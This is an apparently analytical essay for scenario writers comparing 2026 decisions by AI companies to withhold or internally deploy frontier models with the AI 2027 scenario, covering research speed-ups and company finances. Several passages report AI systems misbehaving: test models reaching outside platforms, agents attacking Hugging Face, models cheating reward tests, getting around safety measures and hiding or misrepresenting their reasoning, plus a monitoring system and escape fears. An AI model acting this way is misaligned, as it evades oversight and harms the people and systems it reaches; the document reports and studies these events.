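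OpenAI did sell a lighter model from that generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. A comparison in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) shows it on the company's price list. Selling the smaller model and holding back the larger one superficially resembles OpenBrain's release of Agent-3-mini, but GPT-6.1 Sol may not be a distilled copy of the larger model. OpenAI also said it held the larger model back because it behaved poorly, whereas OpenBrain was happy with Agent-3 and wanted to keep its computing power free.

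In the same period, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems after reporting security incidents in which test models reached outside platforms. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers could use it immediately. In an OpenAI test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, which Infobae reports made the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. A scenario can therefore include a public release that is more capable than the previous model but more restricted in some of what it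 will do.

The most telling detail for judging the assumption is OpenAI's statement, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally deployed model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. OpenAI therefore put on sale the kind of research model that OpenBrain keeps to itself. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier.

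OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Before expanding that use in Codex, its programming tool, the company tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. A careful scenario should therefore include two decisions for each model, first whether staff may use it widely and later whether customers may.

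### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's case is the mildest. When it presented Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, it limited the model to a small group of testers, trusted partners and government work while it continued testing, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the first outside users belonged to the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and partners access to Google's models with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

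The restriction ended two weeks later. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13. Google titled the page "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". People on the free plan still could not use it, but any paying user could, which is enough for a general release.

Google's engineers were also using the model. According to Google's own figures, it increased internal code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and cut rollbacks, where engineers undo a faulty change, by nearly a third. More code does not necessarily mean faster AI research, but the figures do show that a company can use a model internally even when its restricted period is very short.

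Google also dropped a planned model, releasing Argon instead of Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Engadget. Both this case and GPT-6.1 Astra show that a missing release may mean only that the next model was better. An author should not take a gap in a company's version numbers as a sign of secret research use.

### The debate over internal-only models

By November 2026, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether future frontier models should be released publicly at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of November 24, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only. Some of the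 people involved would go further and stop training new models.

They mainly fear losing control of the models. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Companies have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it. In April, Anthropic had worried chiefly about what customers would do with Mythos Preview. The November concern about the models' own behavior is closer to OpenBrain's stated concern that Agent-2 might escape.

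"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that their company was considering internal-only models.

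The article draws on more than two dozen sources, so its claim that a debate was taking place is probably sound. It is weaker evidence for anything more specific, because the sources are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could be a small share of the staff. Mills describes no decision by either company, and both had launched new flagship models earlier that month.

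The employees also fear that executives will put profit before safety and keep releasing models that the employees themselves would hold back. A scenario writer can cite the article as evidence that staff had come to see internal-only deployment as a serious option, but not as evidence that it was company policy.

The article also mentions a compromise, in which a company could keep its best model internal and sell what it produces through products for business, science or mathematics. This compromise is worth considering in a scenario because it would let a developer earn money from a withheld model while giving competitors much less help with their own research. It would fall between restricted access and a limited version, since anyone might buy the results but nobody outside the company could use the model on a problem of their choosing. Business Today's summary of the article adds that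 researchers see risks in internal testing and use too.

### Cases that outsiders never see

The six models in the table are known because their developers announced them, described them in a risk report or had planned to sell them. A model withheld in secret would not appear, so the sample is biased towards openness. The table cannot show whether most held-back models go to outside partners, for example, because giving a model to partners is one of the main ways the public finds out about it.

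The table may be missing some withheld models. Anthropic, for example, trains many exploratory models, and its August report discusses two. Three of the six models in the table are Anthropic's, which may be due more to how much the company publishes than to how much it withholds. All six come from three American companies, so the table provides no evidence about Chinese developers.

Mills' sources also describe unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than the public ones. That is a wider gap than Anthropic reported for Model 2. Both accounts could be right, because a stronger model may have appeared in the three months between them. The sources may also have been thinking of performance in a few fields, such as mathematics, where unreleased models had produced striking results.

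Developers' stated reasons for holding back models are a biased guide to their motives. A developer that withholds a model to protect people from hackers has every reason to announce it, while one that wants to keep a research advantage has good reason to stay silent or to mention only the danger, as OpenBrain does. The public cases could therefore all involve safety or quality even if commercial advantage were a common motive.

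A smaller bias runs in the opposite direction. Journalists rarely cover a model that a company used internally for two uneventful months and then released as planned. The known cases therefore include the dramatic delays and omit most of the routine ones, which makes holding back look more common than it is among models that reach the public. Scenario writers can best use these cases as proof that a given kind of decision is possible, because the cases can't establish how often companies make it.

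### Events compared with AI 2027

Two parts of the *AI 2027* scenario closely resemble what happened in 2026. Companies used stronger models internally than the ones they sold, and they cited danger as a reason for holding models back. *AI 2027* deserves some credit for both, since it came out in April 2025, a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It predicted that this kind of withholding would begin in January 2027, but developers were already restricting their best models about nine months before that.

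No single model matches Agent-2, however. Mythos Preview was dangerous and used internally, but hundreds of outside organisations could use it by June. Model 2 was used internally and had no customers, but Anthropic called it an experiment and gave no warning about its dangers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and it is unknown whether staff kept working with it. A writer could combine these cases into a fictional company that resembles OpenBrain.

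The companies were also more open than OpenBrain, at least about the models they discussed. Only a small circle knows what OpenBrain's Agent-2 can do, while Anthropic announced the restriction of Mythos Preview on the day it took effect and published a system card of more than 240 pages. OpenBrain has no outside customers for Agent-2, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to its partners at $10 per million input tokens (small units of text) and $50 per million output tokens. These partners could compare the model with others and complain about its limits, and they gave Anthropic a commercial reason to widen access.

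The greatest difference is how often the public got a better model. In *AI 2027*, nobody outside OpenBrain can buy a model stronger than Agent-1 from January to July 2027. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, despite scrapping the version between them. Each was its company's top public model and an improvement on the last, unlike the minor releases that *AI 2027* leaves out.

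OpenBrain holds its models back until competitors catch up, but a developer may also release a model well before then because it anticipates their launches. Anthropic estimated that rivals would take 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, so a forecaster applying OpenBrain's rule would have expected a comparable public model in October 2026 at the earliest. Anthropic released one in June. It credited better safeguards, but the prospect of rival launches may also have hurried the release, since Axios had reported in April that OpenAI and others were working on models with similar abilities.

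OpenBrain also treats danger as a reason to withhold models from customers while its own research speeds up. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI responded to danger by interrupting some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and later pausing training. The pauses were brief and followed actual incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Still, they make it hard to assume that a frightened developer will restrict only its customers. If a scenario has a company withhold a dangerous model but use it internally at full speed from the first day, the author should explain why the same danger doesn't slow down the company's own staff.

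The releases of 2026 match the early part of the scenario but can't refute the later part, because OpenBrain withholds nothing for long until January 2027. Evidence for the later part would be a leading company whose best public model stays the same for about six months in 2027 while its staff report growing help from a better one. A company that kept replacing its public model every ten or twelve weeks would be moving away from OpenBrain's behaviour, even if it always had a stronger model internally.

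## Choosing the reason for holding a model back

A scenario writer who has a company withhold a model also has to decide why, because the reason affects what the company does next. A company that fears hackers would use the model would give access to people who fix software vulnerabilities, then release it once its safeguards work. A company that wants to speed up its own research would do neither. The table lists five reasons and the behaviour to expect from each.

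| Reason | Outsiders with access | What the company announces | What ends the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster internal research | None, or a few officials whose goodwill the company needs | As little as possible, or a different reason | Rivals catch up, money runs short, or a better internal model takes over |
| Keeping methods and outputs from rivals | Customers who don't build AI, on strict terms | Impressive results, but not how the model got them | A rival reaches the same level on its own |
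| Fear of misuse or loss of control | Software defenders, safety testers, governments | The danger, often in detail | Better safeguards, or evidence that the model behaves |
| Government pressure | Officials, the military, approved contractors | Whatever officials allow | A change of policy, a treaty, a new administration |
| Too costly or unfinished | None, though customers may get a cheaper model trained on its output | Usually nothing | Lower running costs, or a successor that makes it obsolete |

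A company that withholds a model for research has little reason to prepare it for the public. In *AI 2027*, once Agent-3 looks set to stay in-house, OpenBrain's safety team puts less work into preventing misuse and concentrates on the model's own goals. If a rival's launch later leads the company to release the model, the company first has to build the safeguards it skipped. A scenario writer should therefore allow some weeks between the decision and the launch, or have the company sell a smaller model instead.

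Officials may have access to a model even when no government asked the company to withhold it, so their access is weak evidence of government pressure. OpenBrain briefs the White House because the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop it, and because a friendly government could cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. When a government does press a company to withhold a model, officials decide who else may use it, and politics can determine when the withholding ends, even if the model hasn't changed.

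The second reason depends on how easily rivals can copy a model they can only query. They can distil it without the owner's consent by training their own model on its answers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a newsletter article from January 2025, reports that the chip analyst Dylan Patel credits this method for how quickly open-source developers caught up with GPT-4. A company worried only about copying could still publicise what its model achieves. In 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers noted that its release was still months away. This shows that a company can take credit for a result without letting anyone query the model, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI feared copying.

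Fear of misuse and fear of losing control share a row in the table because companies often cite them together, but they have different implications for internal use. A company worried only about misuse can let staff keep using the model as before, but one worried that the model may act against its developer should also limit what staff let it do, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra. A company that restricts only its customers probably isn't very worried about losing control.

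A detailed public warning fits the fear of misuse, but it also advertises the company's lead to investors and customers. According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, Anthropic published those scores for a model it did not plan to release, one day before Meta introduced its own new model, Muse Spark. A company trying to hide its progress would not have published them, but one that feared hackers or wanted to advertise its lead might have.

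The last reason is easy to confuse with the first, because in both cases staff use the model and customers can't. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would sell the model at a high enough price. If cost is the only obstacle, a high price removes it. If the company wants to keep its research advantage, it would sell only if the payment could buy more research than the sale gives away.

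### The research argument

Most scenarios that withhold a model for long need the research reason, which has four premises:

1. The model speeds up the company's research substantially.
2. Releasing it would slow that research down or expose it to rivals.
3. The advantage compounds, because faster research produces a better model sooner, which speeds up research again.
4. The company expects all this to be worth more than the sales it gives up.

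Only the second and fourth premises are reasons to keep the model from customers. The first and third are reasons to use it, which a company can do while also selling it. Authors tend to focus on the first premise, describing how brilliant the model is at research, and then treat the decision to withhold it as obvious. They also need to explain how a release would hinder the company's research.

Stix and colleagues made the argument in April 2025, starting from labour. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. If a model could do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers might suddenly have the equivalent of tens of millions, and its income from selling access to the model could look small next to the value of that labour. Competition gives the company another reason to keep the model to itself. If the first company to build AGI gains a lead that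 nobody can close, it makes sense to deny rivals any tool that would help them build it. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies may see no reason to release highly capable systems until they have a "champion". They also expect that companies might stop sharing information about their best work, which would make the race somewhat less intense.

"Winner takes all" has two meanings in this argument. Stix and colleagues take the phrase from the International AI Safety Report, which uses it for an ordinary feature of software markets. That report estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run, so a leader can win a large market quickly. A company in that position should sell as much as it can. The argument for withholding needs the other meaning, that whoever reaches AGI first wins, with or without customers. An author who gives competition as the reason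 for withholding should decide whether the company is trying to win the market or to reach AGI first.

Their evidence that companies had already begun to hold models back is thin, as they acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Neither model could do much AI research, so these cases show that companies sometimes wait, but not that they wait for this reason. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, is a better example. It chose this policy openly and from the start, although it has no customers to lose.

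For the second premise, AI Frontiers asks why a company would release an automated researcher that could help competitors catch up. The answer depends on how far ahead the company is, because withholding the model protects its lead only while rivals lack one about as good. In a close race they already have one, so the company gives up sales while denying them very little.

The company can also limit exposure without withholding the model from everyone. It can ban AI research in its terms, as Anthropic did for the first partners with access to Mythos Preview, or refuse to sell to other AI developers. Such a ban is hard to enforce when millions of people write ordinary code with the model, but much easier with forty known partners. The second premise is therefore a better argument for restricted access than for complete secrecy, unless the company is so short of chips that serving even a few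 partners would interfere with its own work.

### Whether the advantage compounds

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a statement in which Anthropic treats compounding as likely. The company expects Claude to find "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. These are improvements that get more out of the same chips, and because they stack, the company expects their number to "grow faster and faster".

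For the advantage to compound, a company's progress multiplier has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose its successive models give it multipliers of 2, 3 and 4, and each new model takes 24 weeks' worth of unaided research to develop. The first successor arrives after 12 weeks, the next after 8 and the third after 6, so the company is speeding up. Now suppose that the easy discoveries come first, and each model takes 50% more research than the one before (24, 36 and 54 weeks' worth). The three models then take 12, 12 and 13.5 weeks. The company still moves much faster than it would without AI, but its pace no longer increases.

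A shortage of chips for experiments could hold the multiplier down. In March 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster. However, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the transcript of a talk, describes improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better ways of getting an existing system to use what it knows. Many of these depend mainly on clever people with new ideas, so abundant AI labour could speed them up a lot even without many more chips. An author who wants strong compounding should have the company get most of its gains from such improvements, at least at first.

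Compounding can also run out, since a company with a high multiplier reaches the limits of better algorithms sooner. In an example from the web version of *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 100 uses up five to ten years' worth of human progress in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then have to wait for a new approach or more chips while its rivals caught up. A company that expects this has a reason to withhold its model for a short, intense period, but less reason to give up its customers for years.

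### Replies to the research argument

One reply is that a company needs outside users. Stix and colleagues themselves note that released systems are more likely to go through several rounds of testing and get feedback from a variety of users, while a company may find an internal model's faults only after something has gone wrong. This reply is weaker for a model meant to do AI research, because the company's own staff are the users whose work matters most. Google, for example, trained a coding assistant called Gemini for Google on its private data and keeps it for its engineers. Losing outside users would hurt more if the company also wanted the model to learn law, medicine or office work.

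Withholding a model also leaves the market to rivals. Customers who can't buy the best model will pay for the second best, and competitors will spend that money on chips for their research. A leader that withholds its model therefore has to expect its lead to grow faster than rivals can close it with that income, and whether it does depends on how long the withholding lasts.

The third reply is the strongest, because it accepts the first and third premises and still rejects the conclusion. A company can sell a model while its own researchers keep using it, though running copies for customers takes chips. In 2024, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI while selling Gemini to the public. OpenAI later sold GPT-6.2 Astra after rating it highly capable of helping to improve AI systems. To answer this reply, an author has to show either that customers would use chips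 the researchers need, or that rivals would gain more from the model than the sales are worth.

### How much AI speeds up research

The first premise is the one for which 2026 provides the most evidence, nearly all of it from the companies themselves.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* describes the company's evidence. On an internal test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also measured an eightfold rise in output, but said this almost certainly overstated the real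 gain because it counted lines of code.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to test than coding. Anthropic compared its models' suggested next research steps with the steps its researchers took, and the models' suggestions were better 64% of the time. However, the company had picked the 129 cases because the human choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that the models have better judgement in general. Tom's Hardware also points out that Anthropic did not separate the contribution of AI help from that of more computing power, more data and human-led research. This is the most serious gap for anyone estimating a progress multiplier, which is meant to isolate the contribution of AI help.

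Faster coding may also speed up research less than it seems to. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster, or 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625). Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

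In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and judged what share of the work they documented belonged at each level. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous. On the company's busiest internal platform, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time.

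The same published index figure could fit either a modest speed-up in research or one close to a doubling. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made the next 64% of the work go 1.5 times as fast, research would go 1.9 times as fast. These are illustrations rather than estimates, because a share of recorded work is not a share of time, people still have to supervise Claude, and experiments still have to run.

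There are good reasons to be careful with the 26% figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of work done by AI. Anthropic also had an interest in a high figure, because it supports a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. The announcement came a few days after that call, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which could eventually provide a check.

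An earlier review by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, raised two objections to Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and older models. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubted the evidence from staff surveys because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By that reasoning, an author can't conclude that the speed-up is small just because Claude still needs supervision.

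The best upper limit on the multiplier comes from Anthropic's April assessment of its Mythos Preview, which implies a value below 3, though the company has since built better models.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September, in a post called *Research acceleration*. The company said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, someone had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system would help a research team, but OpenAI did not show that the team's overall progress had doubled or tripled.

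For a scenario set in late 2026, a multiplier between 1.3 and 2 is therefore easy to defend, while 3 requires the author to assume that the companies are understating their progress or have better models than they describe. OpenBrain still sells its best model at a multiplier of 1.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept selling theirs while publishing these figures. If a fictional company withholds its model at a similar level, the author needs a stronger second premise, such as a severe chip shortage or a rival that would gain an unusual amount.

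### The theory of a hidden GPT-5

An outsider can easily read a motive into a company's silence. An article in The Algorithmic Bridge, for example, proposed that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it in-house because it was worth more there than it would be if released to millions of ChatGPT users. The article called this "pure speculation" and claimed no inside information.

The theory began with another missing model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes, and in October 2024 it released an improved version of the middle one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the larger Opus that people were expecting. Some observers thought the training had failed. Others suspected that Anthropic had removed the model's name from its website to reassure investors before a funding round. In November Amodei said that the company still planned to have a 3.5 Opus. Two days later, Bloomberg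 reported that the model was better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost. In December Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, said instead that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for Sonnet.

All of these explanations were consistent with the company's silence. Only the reports from Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis added other evidence. They disagreed about how well the model had turned out, but both pointed to cost. SemiAnalysis argued that releasing the large model made no economic sense when the company could sell a cheaper one that had learned from it. It also credited user data for part of Sonnet's improvement, so even in this account the company relied on its customers.

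The Algorithmic Bridge then argued that OpenAI had probably made the same choice, since it faced the same pressure on a larger scale, with some 300 million people using its product every week. It cited an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of the number attributed to GPT-4, though GPT-4o performed better. A hidden teacher model could explain this, but so could training a small model on far more data than usual, which Erdil thought OpenAI might have done.

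OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025. The public release of a model with that name is strong evidence against the theory that OpenAI would keep GPT-5 because it was more valuable inside the company. The release doesn't settle whether OpenAI already had a usable version in January. If it did, the wait of about seven months was only about a month longer than the one for GPT-4, and ordinary testing or high running costs could explain it. The theory could therefore have been right that the model existed but wrong about why OpenAI hadn't released it.

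The article would be easier to judge if it predicted what would follow from each motive. If cost was the obstacle, OpenAI would release GPT-5 once it could run the model cheaply. If OpenAI valued its research advantage more than sales, it would keep the model until a rival caught up, or replace it internally without ever releasing it. A scenario's author chooses both the motive and the events that follow, so a scenario should include these predictions.

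### Writing mixed motives that readers can test

Companies rarely do anything for a single reason, and *AI 2027* is realistic in giving OpenBrain several for withholding its model: danger in public, research in private, and, in a note, further training and routine delay. But if a scenario assumes that a company talks about danger while really wanting to do research, anything the company does can seem to confirm it. Withholding the model can be read as protecting its research, publishing a long safety report as hiding its motive, and releasing the model as a step it was forced to take.

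An author can avoid this by ranking the motives and then removing them on different dates. Suppose a company withholds a model in March and announces that it is too good at hacking. The company is also short of chips, and its executives want to keep a research tool from their nearest rival. In May, outside testers confirm that new safeguards block the hacking. In July, a new data centre ends the chip shortage. In September, the rival launches an equally good model.

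Each motive leads to a different release date, which readers can compare with what real companies do in similar circumstances. If the company mainly feared hacking, it should release its model by about June. If the shortage of chips mattered more, it should release it in the summer. If it waits until the rival's launch, the research advantage was probably the main motive. If all three obstacles disappeared in the same month, readers could not tell from the release why the company had waited.

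*AI 2027* gives readers only part of what they need to test why OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. The release of Agent-3-mini suggests that competition matters more to OpenBrain than danger, but the company never names a condition under which it would release Agent-2. The reason would be easier to test if the scenario added, for example, that in March the safety team declares Agent-2 safe enough to sell and the executives still withhold it. A reader in 2027 could then look for a real company that keeps withholding a model after its stated obstacle to release is gone.

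People at the same company can also have different reasons for holding a model back. A safety team may want to withhold it because it is dangerous, a research director because researchers need the chips, and a chief executive because officials have asked. They agree until one of those reasons disappears, and then they argue. An author can use that argument as a scene, as long as someone wins it and the company's next decision follows from the winner's reason.

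## Checking that the company can afford to withhold

A company that keeps its best model off the market still has to pay for chips, staff and data centres. It may run out of money, or it may have too few chips to both serve customers and do its own research. An author needs to check each limit separately, because a company with plenty of cash can still be short of chips.

### OpenBrain's budget and two real ones

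In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power, so investors have to pay part of its compute bill. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives the same compute costs but revenue of $45 billion, which is enough to cover them. An author who borrows this company should use one set of figures throughout.

The closest real companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. The accounts in the filing run to the end of June. Half-year accounts in such filings are usually unaudited, but the company is legally liable for false statements in them. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so most figures about it come from journalists who quote unnamed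 people.

| | OpenBrain in *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $35 billion | About $35 billion expected (press) | $16.3 billion to June (filing), $16.8 billion from July to September (press) |
| Compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (testimony) | $8.95 billion to June (filing) |
| Cash flow | Not given | About $45 billion out over the year (press) | $3.4 billion in, to June (filing) |
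| Money in hand | Not given | More than $130 billion at the end of September (company statement) | $131 billion (filing), then $81 billion from its listing (press) |
| Stock market listing | Not given | Planned for the first half of 2027 (press) | November 2026 |

OpenAI's sales are almost exactly what the scenario expected of OpenBrain. The Turkish broadcaster NTV, in *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), summarises American press reports that put OpenAI's 2026 revenue at about $35 billion. OpenAI's compute costs are higher than OpenBrain's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

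Those two figures leave a gap of $15 billion, but NTV reports that OpenAI is on course to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it forecast in February. The figures come from different sources and may not match exactly, but an author who compares only revenue and compute costs could miss two-thirds of the cash a company like this uses.

OpenAI's growth has also stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, puts its run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, a level it had already reached two months earlier. OpenAI had hoped to be well above that by now, though the figure matches Dean's forecast for the leading company at the end of the year. The run rate is much higher than the $35 billion OpenAI expects to book in 2026 because it scales recent revenue up to a full year.

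Anthropic is in a stronger position. If its sales from October to December only match those of the previous three months, it will take in about $50 billion this year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. The same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of that was not cash. Some investors had lent Anthropic money that they could convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, accounting rules required it to record $72.4 billion of that rise as a loss. Cash flow is a better measure of how long a company can withhold a model. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, calculates that $3.4 billion more came in than went out over the half-year.

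Google DeepMind doesn't face the same cash limit, because its parent company has other income. At the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash than Anthropic among companies other than banks, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Google could pay for DeepMind's research for years without selling a new model. But DeepMind has to share Google's chips. Epoch AI guesses that it uses slightly under half of them, while the rest serve cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. If the leading laboratory in a scenario belongs to a large company, the scenario's author should worry less about when the money runs out and more about whether the parent will give the laboratory chips that cloud customers would pay to use.

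Even a rich parent company can afford only so much AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that spending on data centres and equipment now takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares this autumn, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Dean's forecast excludes the parent company altogether. If Google or Meta took the lead, he would treat its AI work as if it were a separate company with its own revenue and costs. This makes the companies easier to compare, but it leaves out the subsidy that would make withholding affordable.

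### How long the money lasts

A company with $60 billion in cash that spends $8 billion a month and takes in $5 billion would run out of money in 20 months. If it withheld its new model and rivals' public models overtook the one it sells, its revenue might fall by 3% a month. Over 15 months it would then spend $120 billion and take in about $61 billion, leaving it with roughly $1 billion.

| What happens to monthly revenue | How long the $60 billion lasts |
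|---|---|
| Grows 3% a month | It never runs out; the company breaks even in month 17 with about $33 billion left |
| Stays at $5 billion | 20 months |
| Falls 3% a month | About 15 months |
| Falls 5% a month | About 14 months |
| Falls 10% a month | About 12 months |
| Stops at once | 7.5 months |

The company can carry on for a year even if its revenue falls by 10% a month. A scenario writer can therefore have it withhold a model for six months without forecasting sales carefully, but would need to explain where the money comes from if it withholds the model for two years.

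The cost of withholding is the difference between what the company earns and what it would have earned by releasing the model. If a release would have kept revenue growing by 3% a month, the company would have taken in about $93 billion over those 15 months, so withholding has cost it $32 billion. Comparing the falling revenue with a flat $5 billion a month would put the cost at only $14 billion.

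The company also can't wait until month 15 to look for more money. NTV reports that OpenAI set out a fundraising plan in September and had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted by early December. A company that wants a six-month margin has to release the model, cut its spending or find new investors by month nine.

AI companies may find it difficult to cut spending because they book chips long before they know how many customers they will have. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes these payments whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. If they leave, the company can use the chips for research, but it still owes the same amount.

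### How fast sales would fall

Customers leave when a rival offers something better or cheaper, not because the developer has a better model it hasn't released. The 3% monthly fall in the example is therefore an assumption about rivals, and it should start only when their models overtake the company's public one. If the company is six months ahead of its rivals when it starts withholding, it may lose few customers during those six months.

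Anthropic's filing suggests that relying on old models for long is risky. Model versions released from April to September brought in over 80% of its revenue from July to September, as OnlyCFO highlights. This shows how quickly customers switch models, and many of them pay by usage, so a rival can win their business without waiting for a contract to end. The figure doesn't show that customers would have left Anthropic if it had released nothing, since they had newer Anthropic versions to move to.

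The events of 2026 suggest that weak releases at first slow a company's growth rather than reduce its sales. The Wall Street Journal's sources blame OpenAI's flat autumn largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models also lost ground to its rivals' in practical quality over the summer. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in three months, but it had more than doubled in the previous three. Neither company went half a year without a better public model, so we can't tell from either case what would happen if one did.

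Anthropic has shown that a company can withhold its best model for a short time at little visible cost. It kept Mythos Preview from ordinary customers for most of April through June. During those three months its revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Its other models were still good enough to sell, and it had more demand than it could serve.

OpenBrain's finances in 2027 are harder to believe. Dean expects the leading company's revenue to reach $140 billion that year, about three times his figure for 2026. OpenBrain has to achieve much of this growth with Agent-1 as its best public model, which will be more than a year old by the summer. Regular updates and the cheaper Agent-1-mini would help, and businesses may still be learning how to use the models they have. But rivals were close behind when Agent-1-mini came out. An author who reuses the plot should lower the revenue or explain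 why customers stay.

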